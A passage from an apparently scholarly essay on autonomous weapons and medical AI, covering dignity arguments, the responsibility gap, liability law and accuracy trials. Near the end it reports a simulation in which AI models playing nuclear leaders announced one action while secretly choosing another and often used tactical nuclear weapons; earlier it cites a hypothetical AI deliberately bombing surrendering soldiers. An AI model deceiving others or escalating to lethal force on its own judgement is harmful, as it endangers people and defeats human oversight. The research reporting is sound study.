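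Machine killing may also wrong the people on whose behalf the army fights. Heyns (2017) wrote that a state that hands killing to machines denies its own citizens the opportunity to make moral decisions, and so injures their dignity too. Rosert and Sauer worry that if no soldier carries the burden of having killed, a society will lose touch with humanitarian norms. In his 2013 report, Heyns supported a similar idea by noting that the leaders who had personally made the central decisions of two world wars went on to found the United Nations, and that no global war has followed. The absence of global war could have other causes, such as nuclear weapons. The claim that machine killing makes a country callous is a prediction about the effect of many thousands of strikes, so the example of the single truck cannot test it.

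In a variation on this case, the software kills the four soldiers, while the officer, who has a worse view of the road, also kills a family in a passing car. Few people would say that the officer's strike was better because someone had deliberated, and Purves and colleagues would not have to say so. They describe a strong moral reason against autonomous weapons that is always present but that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes. An intrinsic objection therefore need not be absolute. Asaro answers that a machine with the better view should advise the officer and leave the decision to her. That works when she has time and a radio link. But as Sparrow notes, a weapon that has to contact its operator loses much of its usefulness, which comes from its speed and its ability to fight where communications fail. When there is no time or no link,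 the absolute version of the argument requires accepting the family's deaths, and neither Heyns nor Asaro gives a convincing reason to do that.

### Dignity as the basis for a ban

Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first. The usual argument against autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants. That argument worked against mines and cluster bombs, but better sensors might answer it here. It also implies that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe, and it invites states to settle for limits such as using the weapons only at sea, whereas the dignity argument applies to sailors too. Polls suggest that the public would be receptive: in a 2018 survey, 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. Rosert and Sauer answer the complaint that dignity is vague by arguing that proportionality and even "civilian" are vague, and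 the law of war relies on both.

Sharkey, who supports a ban, disagrees about the emphasis. She prefers to rest the case mainly on what the machines cannot do, with dignity as one reason among several. Her survey of the literature finds dignity treated as an inborn worth that nobody can take away, as a status that humiliation can destroy, and as a list of basic rights. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom she discusses, holds the last view and thinks autonomous weapons violate the dignity of civilians mainly by causing dread, which ordinary missiles also do. The term's ambiguity also makes promises hard to interpret. When scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST, its president pledged to do no research "counter to human dignity", which Sharkey points out could rule out all military work or only autonomous weapons.

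The disagreement is partly about how technology will develop, and the assumption that machines will always be incompetent looks weaker than it did in 2018. But Rosert and Sauer need an argument that does more than survive improvements in technology. "Proportionality" is vague, but lawyers have spent decades applying it to cases, while dignity has no comparable body of decisions about weapons. If the wrong can be outweighed, as the two strikes suggest, dignity supports a strong presumption against such weapons, and a flat ban also requires the claim that states would abuse any exceptions.

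### Refusing care, ending it and saving lives

Leo's words about irreversible decisions also apply to hospitals, and he seems to have intended this. When he presented the encyclical, he warned of algorithms that may deny people healthcare, according to The Catholic Herald (2026). Asaro had also suggested that similar arguments might apply to automated denials of healthcare. Heyns took a narrower view. He wrote that robots already affect life and death through surgery and disaster rescue, but that in none of those cases do they make the decision to kill.

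Refusing to pay for a treatment is not killing, so the premise about killing does not apply directly, but a similar one does. A patient whose insurer denies her coverage based on a program's output can reasonably want a person to hear why the rule does not fit her case. This is Asaro's due-process point, and unlike someone killed on the battlefield, she can still contest the decision. A prompt appeal to someone with the power to reverse the refusal answers most of the objection.

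A strict reading of the argument would condemn the formula that rations donor livers, because it does not consider any patient's worth. But a surgeon who compared the worth of two patients would offend against dignity far more. When several people have an equal claim to something scarce, applying one impersonal rule to all of them can be a way of respecting them. Armies cannot use this defence, because enemy soldiers are not claiming a share of something scarce.

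In medicine, the argument applies most strongly to withdrawing life support, because someone takes a step after which a particular patient dies. That decision depends on what more treatment would do for her and on what she would have wanted. A program may forecast her chances better than her doctors can, but the forecast does not determine whether a small chance is worth the suffering to her. If software switched off the ventilator whenever the forecast fell below a threshold, nobody would have considered that question. But if she had left written instructions to stop treatment after two weeks without improvement, a machine that followed them would be carrying out her own judgement about her life.

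The dignity argument requires human judgement for killing but not for rescue. Killing someone overrides a claim that everyone has, so it requires a justification, and the argument is about who can supply one. Saving someone ordinarily overrides no claim. A defibrillator can serve a man's interests without appreciating his worth. Waiting for a human to approve the shock would usually kill him, whereas waiting for a human to approve a strike spares the target. The contrast is less clear in war, where a target who lives may go on to kill someone else. It reverses for a patient who has refused resuscitation, because reviving her automatically wrongs her by overriding her decision, even though it saves her life.

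## The argument from responsibility

Asaro's point that a machine cannot answer for what it does leads to an argument that does not depend on dignity. When a weapon kills people it should not have killed, their relatives want to know who did it and why, and a court may want to put somebody on trial. If nobody can be held responsible for the deaths, the argument goes, armies should not use the weapon.

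Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so anyone who follows it is in control and responsible for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because nobody can write down beforehand what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it can't avoid making errors. Matthias concluded that nobody controls such machines well enough to deserve the blame, and that society would go on using them anyway.

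Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, bases a case against autonomous weapons on the same difficulty. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI has not malfunctioned. It knew they were surrendering and bombed them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow holds that an army may fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that none of the programmer, the commander or the machine can be, so armies may not use such weapons.

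### Why someone has to answer

Sparrow thinks that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". He adds that relatives are entitled to an explanation, and that war crimes will multiply if courts have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. He objects to landmines for the same reason.

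The premise is plausible, but it matters which deaths it covers. If it covers only wrongful deaths, the objection does not apply to a weapon that never kills wrongly. If it covers every death, the objection applies even to such a weapon, but it is easier to answer there than in cases of wrongful death, because an officer can readily defend having ordered a lawful attack.

### The programmer, the machine and the child soldier

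Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers who were not negligent. If they told the army about the weapon's limits, the army took on the risk. And if the weapon learns, the programmers are no more responsible for its choices than parents are for the choices of a child who has left home. The first reason only passes responsibility to the buyer. The second relies on a weak comparison, since parents do not design their children for a task, test them and sell them.

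He is more convincing about the machine. Punishing it would only be possible if it could suffer, and if people would regret that suffering should it turn out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks autonomous weapons create no responsibility gap. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility (and may have rights); otherwise, the people who made and used it are responsible. Genuine accidents can still happen, as with any equipment. Robillard also worries that talk of a gap encourages designers to stop asking whether they were at fault.

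Sparrow had already described a case that seems to fall between Robillard's two options. Child soldiers act on their own initiative, so their commanders do not fully control them, yet they are too young to be blamed. He expects intelligent weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, and Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone is likewise responsible if he crashes. The limited competence of the person who acts does not excuse the person who handed over the weapon and, if anything, makes her more responsible.

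Unlike Kony, a commander who launches a carefully tested drone does not want unjust killings, so whether she is to blame depends on the risk she took.

### Accepting a known risk

Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that go astray, because she accepted that risk when she fired. He thinks this reasoning does not apply when a weapon chooses its own targets, because she would then take the blame for decisions she did not control.

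Himmelreich (2019) replies in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that the officer who deploys the weapon controls the risk. If a killer has two captives and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random, he does not control which one dies, but he is plainly responsible. Similarly, an officer who sends a drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular group of surrendering soldiers, but she does control whether anybody faces that danger. This is little more than control over the launch, so her responsibility must depend on what she knew at the time. Himmelreich thinks she will usually know enough, because armies test weapons and tell commanders how often they fail.

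He also separates being answerable from being blameworthy. If the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die, he has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but he deserves blame only if he was reckless or negligent. The same standard suits the officer if she could have chosen not to launch. If her superiors gave her no other weapon and ordered the attack, the question is whether they are responsible. This is why Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the answer in the chain of command.

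Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will still be nobody's fault. They compare a weapon to a bridge. Regulators set the standard it must meet, engineers build to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood still brings the bridge down, nobody is to blame, because making it stronger would have wasted resources. Weapons could have a similar standard, and a civilian might die even though everyone had met it. They would allow this only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if the risk is as low as technology permits. However, the comparison depends on being able to measure the risk. Engineers have long records of floods, but an enemy who changes tactics can make a weapon fail in ways that no test predicted.

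Criminal responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does is harder to assign than moral responsibility. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* introduces the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that could help. The obvious candidate is command responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of them and did not try to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Prosecutors could charge an officer directly if she meant the weapon to kill civilians, but they would struggle if she was merely careless, because most war crimes in the statute require intent. The intent requirement also protects an officer who is careless with human pilots, so it is a reason to change the criminal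 law for both cases.

### Paying without blame

Another way to close the gap is strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they were not at fault. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, suggests borrowing it from the law on medicines. Simpson and Müller give the example of an antimalarial drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even though it did nothing wrong by selling a drug that does more good than harm. Strict liability also gives makers a reason to prevent failures that no inspector would have caught.

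Compensation is not a full substitute for holding someone to blame. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. An American appeals court threw out the families' claims in 1992, including those against the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system, because the shooting had happened in combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without accepting legal liability, but nobody stood trial. Human beings made the decision to fire, so a lack of accountability cannot be a problem only with autonomous weapons.

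### The moral crumple zone

Armies and companies may be tempted to avoid the responsibility gap by putting a person beside the machine and making her responsible for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that person can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

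In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The crew pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and 228 people died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also points out that regulators certify autopilot software as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. She does not oppose automation, which she credits with making flying much safer.

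A self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. The software had misidentified her, and Volvo's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off while Uber's system drove. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some responsibility, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television show, but so did the engineers who left a bored person as the only safeguard.

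Courts can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot had bent down to look for his phone. The jurors assigned two thirds of the fault to him and one third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

A rule that a human must approve every strike meets Sparrow's condition on paper, because it identifies someone to hold responsible. Sparrow himself saw the weakness of this, since a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile is relying on a judgement he cannot check. If an officer has a few seconds for each target and cannot see the evidence behind it, requiring her approval shifts the blame to her without giving her control. Her superiors may also defer to the software. Filler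 (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. An approval rule can therefore put the blame on the wrong person, while the people who chose the system and set the pace of work escape scrutiny.

The nearest human does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to the operators having no way to know about the fault, and partly to the months of investigation that preceded press coverage.

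### When a doctor relies on software

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent practitioner and that this caused the harm. Suppose a program misses a tumour on a lung scan, and the radiologist agrees that there is no cancer. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the radiologist who agreed was negligent, and the program's result does not excuse her. If no competent radiologist would have seen it, she was not negligent, and the patient has to seek compensation from the hospital that bought the program or the company that made it.

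If the doctor instead overrides the program and the program was wrong, she has usually prevented harm. If her own choice also turns out badly, a court judges it like any other medical decision. If the program was right, the case depends on whether she had a good reason to override it. Courts compare doctors with their colleagues, so following usual practice is often legally safer, even when the program recommends something better. That will change as more doctors use these programs, and ignoring a good one may eventually be negligent.

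The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. That is fair if they can evaluate those recommendations. American law also often lets makers of drugs and devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. A company could list every known weakness of its software in a long manual and expect a doctor who has ten minutes per patient to remember them all. That would make her a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for the failures of a system she has little control over.

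Requiring a doctor to check the result is not always possible. Matthias discussed a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy samples, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Where no expert can check the result, a patient who receives a false diagnosis may have nobody to sue except the maker.

### The revised EU directive

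The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software will count as a product even when supplied over the internet, and providers of AI systems will count as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A maker will no longer be able to avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from the maker's own updates or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

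The directive also addresses Matthias's argument. Courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and the preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. The directive would not compensate the stranded executive in his example, because it covers injury, property and data but not missed meetings. Patients can rarely inspect a diagnostic program, so courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. If the company refuses, the courts will presume that the product is defective unless the company can prove otherwise.

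This does not make a company liable for every wrong answer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a program whose maker discloses that it misses a small share of tumours may meet that standard even when it misses one. Makers can also argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so a small responsibility gap remains. The directive does not cover services, which leaves malpractice to national law. The European Commission proposed a companion law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

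National governments have been slow to write the EU's new product liability rules into law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted its implementing law by June 2026, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. In Britain the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but the law has not changed. American courts decide case by case whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against a chatbot company.

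### A ban, or liability settled beforehand

Sparrow conceded in 2007 that the autonomous weapons of the day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument was about more independent machines, and the replies to it show that much of the responsibility gap they create depends on arrangements people can change. Before each launch, an army can name an officer who has seen the test results, has the power to refuse, and must explain what happened. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute causation or their share of the fault. Rules like these would also help make decisions traceable, as Pope Leo demands in his encyclical.

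Liability assigned in advance has to be fair to whoever bears it. It is reasonable to make a company pay even when it was not at fault, because it profits from the product and can insure itself. Imprisoning an officer who was not at fault would be the injustice that Sparrow feared, so punishment should depend on what the officer knew or should have known. Nobody would then be to blame for some wrongful deaths, as already happens with artillery and surgery.

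The argument does support prohibiting a weapon that nobody has tested in conditions like those where it will be used, or one whose commander has no real chance to refuse, because nobody could fairly accept responsibility for it. It supports a wider ban only if armies will not enforce the rules against their own officers, and the *Vincennes* case gives some reason to believe they will not. European patients will soon be able to ask a court to make a software company hand over its records, but the family of someone who dies in a foreign air strike can seldom ask a court to make an army do so. The argument from responsibility therefore supports a ban more strongly in war than in medicine.

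## The argument from error, and the reply that machines may err less

Someone who would accept a perfectly accurate machine may still distrust existing ones because they make mistakes. Judging this objection requires data on how often the machine errs, who is harmed when it does, and how well the people it would replace perform.

Even if machines err no more often than people, opponents can argue that they err in worse ways. A program can fail at something nobody would expect it to get wrong, so its users cannot guess when to doubt it. One flaw repeats everywhere the program runs. A program that did well in testing may also do badly on cases unlike those in the tests.

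The best general-purpose models are still erratic. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average score fell to 85.8%. A hospital that sees similar cases every day needs consistent accuracy.

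The test consists of questions that had already defeated at least one model, so it exaggerates how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Models have also made significant progress on the test in six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. That is a bad sign for using such models in weapons, which mostly have to identify what is in front of them.

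A program for pneumonia patients shows the danger of a repeated flaw. It learned from hospital records to predict who would die, and it ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records did show this, but only because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to choose whom to send home would have made the same mistake with one asthmatic patient after another. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion may catch an error that running the same program again would repeat.

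### What a ban would cost

Defenders of the machines reply that people also make mistakes. If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than the people it would replace, prohibiting it leads to more deaths.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes this argument about war in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. Soldiers have always committed atrocities, out of revenge, fear, poor training or hatred, and Arkin thinks modern war puts them in conditions that no human being was designed for. A robot has no need to protect itself, as Heyns also noted, and it can have better sensors than human eyes and be built without anger. Arkin argues that if robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, using them might even be a moral duty. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which has called for a ban on such robots, has said something similar about precision-guided bombs in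 cities.

Arkin attributes the *Vincennes* crew's attack on the Iranian airliner to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. The ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The soldiers who shot down the British jet with a Patriot missile made the opposite mistake by trusting a computer that was wrong.

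Arkin is known for opposing a ban, but he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He thinks robots can eventually outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and he lists recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, among the unsolved problems. His own prototype had run only in simulation. In a later exchange, he limited the weapons to specialised missions, such as countering snipers, clearing rooms and guarding the demilitarised zone between the Koreas, and to intense wars between states. Even Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical case for these weapons in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

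On Arkin's list, the demilitarised zone is a more convincing setting than a room in a city, because hardly any civilians have reason to be in the zone, while the room may contain a family. However, North Korean soldiers who defect sometimes cross the zone on foot.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, but that professionals overestimate their own ability at these tasks and undervalue the methods. If he is right, doctors' confidence in their own judgement is poor evidence that patients are safer when doctors decide.

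Supporters of this position also argue that people can trust a program that cannot explain itself if it has been carefully tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually proved the theory false. Careful testing protected patients better than the surgeons' explanation did. Choosing a less accurate program because its reasoning is easier to follow would mean more missed diagnoses.

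The pneumonia program is the hardest case for this view because it was more accurate than the alternatives, yet acting on its ranking could have killed people. It predicted who would die under the usual care, whereas a doctor choosing whom to send home needs to know who would die without that care. Testing the program's accuracy on old records would not reveal this difference. Examining how it ranked patients might, and so would a trial in which doctors acted on the ranking, though some patients would be harmed before the problem was found. The reply is therefore strongest when researchers have tested the program in the job it will do.

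### Scans, records and patients

Breast screening comes closest to meeting that condition. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence for AI helping doctors is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms did not rise significantly, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

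At those rates, forbidding the AI in a programme that screens 100,000 women would leave about 140 cancers undetected in that round. Some might never have caused harm, but most of the extra cancers found with AI were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that this makes a real benefit more likely. The AI group also had 12% fewer cancers that were diagnosed between screenings, although the difference was not statistically significant.

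MASAI compared radiologists working with and without AI. The ScreenTrustCAD trial also tested AI without a radiologist, by having several combinations of readers judge the same scans. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer, a small enough difference that the researchers judged it no worse than the two radiologists.

Machines outperform doctors by a much wider margin in diagnosis from a patient's history, but most of the evidence comes from written cases. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published results for MAI-DxO, a system that chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its possible diagnoses as the answers arrive. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that it solved 83.2% of 304 difficult cases, compared with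 36.1% for general physicians. On 325 cases from emergency records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

An earlier version of the comparison was unfair to the doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) barred them from search engines and all other outside resources, partly because the answers were online. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that in the 2026 comparison, doctors using textbooks and the internet still did less than half as well as the system on the hard cases. Those cases were highly unusual, though, and a general physician who saw one in practice could refer the patient to a specialist.

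Models have also done better than doctors in tests on the records of real patients, though by smaller margins. At a hospital in Zhejiang, China, three general-purpose models reached the right main diagnosis for 86% to 90% of 154 emergency patients, compared with 77.5% for junior doctors, according to *Performance evaluation of large language models*. In April 2026 an American team also found that a model diagnosed emergency patients better than doctors did. But the model worked from text alone, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) noted, and a doctor at the bedside also has to interpret images, sounds and the patient's manner.

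A model that talks to patients first has to get the information it needs from them. According to The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, Mira and Google's AMIE matched or beat doctors in studies published in *Nature* in June 2026, but they interviewed simulated patients by text, and the experts behind them said they were not ready for real medicine. An earlier study in a working clinic, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), provides better evidence about AMIE. The system interviewed real primary care patients by text chat, without seeing their medical records, and its diagnoses and treatment plans were about as good overall as the doctors', which is respectable but far from twice as good. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that near-perfect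 scores on medical licensing exams do not necessarily carry over to real use by people who consult a chatbot on their own.

A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient ends up better off. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in Kenya that measured patient outcomes directly. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant checked their notes during the consultation and raised alerts, at a cost of about four US cents per patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted those whose treatment failed within 14 days.

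Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 serious alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the assistant's advice was usually sound, but officers followed it fully in only a fifth of those cases, which may be one reason it had so little effect. Six patients died during the trial, none because of the AI as far as reviewers could tell. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

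So opponents of medical AI can no longer rely on the premise that machines diagnose worse than doctors. It is false for mammograms and written cases, and seems doubtful for emergency records. Their premise that good test results may not carry over to the clinic is better supported, because the AI's advantage shrank as the tests came closer to ordinary care. The defenders' claim that a ban would lead to more deaths is plausible for breast screening, where the AI finds cancers that people miss, but unproven for the clinics in Kenya.

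### Ten thousand triage decisions

Microsoft's researchers plan to test MAI-DxO next on triage in a Boston emergency department, where staff sort patients by how urgently they need care. The overall error rate would not be enough to decide whether such a system should be allowed.

Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 triage decisions a year. Its nurses get 6% of them wrong, or 600, and a program would get 4% wrong, or 400. By that count the program is better, and banning it would lead to 200 more errors a year.

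Now suppose all 400 of the program's errors fall on one group of 1,000 patients, perhaps people who speak little of the local language. The program's error rate for them is 40%. If the nurses' errors are spread evenly, their error rate for the same group is 6%, or 60 errors. For the other 9,000 patients, the program makes no errors and the nurses make 540.

| Who does the triage | Errors among the group of 1,000 | Errors among the other 9,000 | Total |
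|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Program | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Nurses for the group, program for everyone else | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A patient who did not know which group she would be in should choose the program, because a 4% risk is better than a 6% risk. Once she knows that she speaks little of the language, she should want a nurse. Telling her that the hospital makes fewer errors overall is not much of an answer, since the program raises her risk and the improvement goes entirely to other people.

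The hospital could instead send her group to the nurses and everyone else to the program. It would then make 60 errors, far fewer than under a ban or unrestricted use. But to do this it has to know about the group, and it might not. Suppose the maker tested the program on 1,000 patients somewhere else, only ten of whom belonged to the group. The program would get about four of those ten wrong and everybody else right, for an error rate of 0.4%. The maker could honestly report that figure, and the program would still be wrong about one patient in 25 at the new hospital.

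The comparison also depends on the kind of error. If a fifth of the nurses' errors and half of the program's leave a seriously ill patient in the waiting room, the nurses endanger 120 people a year and the program endangers 200, even though the program makes fewer errors. The calculation can also favour the program, because real nurses' errors would not fall evenly across patient groups. A hospital that has never broken down its nurses' results by group has no basis for calling the program less fair.

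All of this counts against both banning triage software generally and approving it on average performance alone. It supports a licence that requires results for each group of patients, separate figures for dangerous errors, and a new check when the software moves to a hospital with different patients.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't run randomised trials of nuclear crises, so they simulate them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

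Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (the smaller kind meant for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

These rates are alarming, but they do not show that machines would handle a crisis worse than people. Payne's games had no human players and no real deaths, and stronger models have since replaced the three he tested. He does cite a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which used even older models and found them significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

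The more lasting lesson is how much one model's behaviour changed with the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight matches. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different storylines, so he cannot fully separate their effects. Whatever the cause, a tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 restrained, perhaps too restrained.

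The other models made that mistake during play. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, often threatening more than it did. On the final turn, Gemini cited this pattern of empty threats and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that the pattern might be hiding a real strike but still forecast that none would come. People misjudge their enemies in the same way, so these errors alone are no reason to prefer human judgement. But they suggest that a good record of predicting an opponent can be a poor guide to future accuracy once the opponent has a reason to change.

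### Why testing is harder in war

Unlike a tumour, an enemy soldier will change his appearance to fool the software looking for him. Armies build decoy tanks, hide real ones under nets and move launchers in vehicles that look civilian. An army can test a weapon against known tricks, but its enemy will be looking for new ones. A trick that fools one gunner may not fool the next, but one that fools a weapon is likely to fool every weapon running the same software until someone notices and fixes the flaw.

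Deception can also put civilians at greater risk. If fighters learn that an autonomous weapon does not target people carrying farm tools, they will carry farm tools. The army must then either accept that the weapon will fail to attack some fighters or change its settings so that it starts hitting farmers. Human soldiers face the same dilemma, but they may notice other differences between a farmer and a fighter that nobody thought to include in the settings.

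It is also easier to find out who was right in medicine than in war. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared AI with an emergency doctor on the chest X-rays of 920 patients, each of whom had a more detailed CT scan within four hours. The researchers checked the AI's and the doctor's readings against the scans and found that the two tended to make different mistakes. A military strike often destroys the evidence. The attacker may not control the ground afterwards, witnesses may disagree about who was in the building, and the army that fired has a motive not to investigate. Nobody may ever learn whether someone the weapon did not fire on was a fighter.

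Arkin's argument depends on that missing information. He writes that existing law already forbids armies to use such weapons until the weapons are shown to distinguish adequately between civilians and combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. The law would therefore allow a weapon that met this standard, and in practice the army that wants the weapon would judge whether it does. Simulations and firing ranges can show that a weapon performs badly, but they cannot establish that it performs better than soldiers against an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

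An army could gather better evidence without letting the software fire. It could run the software alongside its officers for a year, record what the software would have attacked, and have outsiders investigate both sets of targets. The investigators would need access to the places the officers struck and those they did not, including places in enemy territory. Until somebody can do that, the argument from error supports a moratorium on weapons that search for human targets among civilians. It gives much less support to a ban on weapons that fire at incoming missiles over open sea, where conditions vary less and a ship's crew soon finds out whether the weapon worked.

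## What human control requires and whether it works

Arguments about autonomous weapons and medical software often end in the same compromise of allowing the machine but requiring a person to check it. Guterres's rule that machines inform and humans decide is one version. This works only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong and can do something about it. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have written several formulas meant to guarantee this.

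### The formulas

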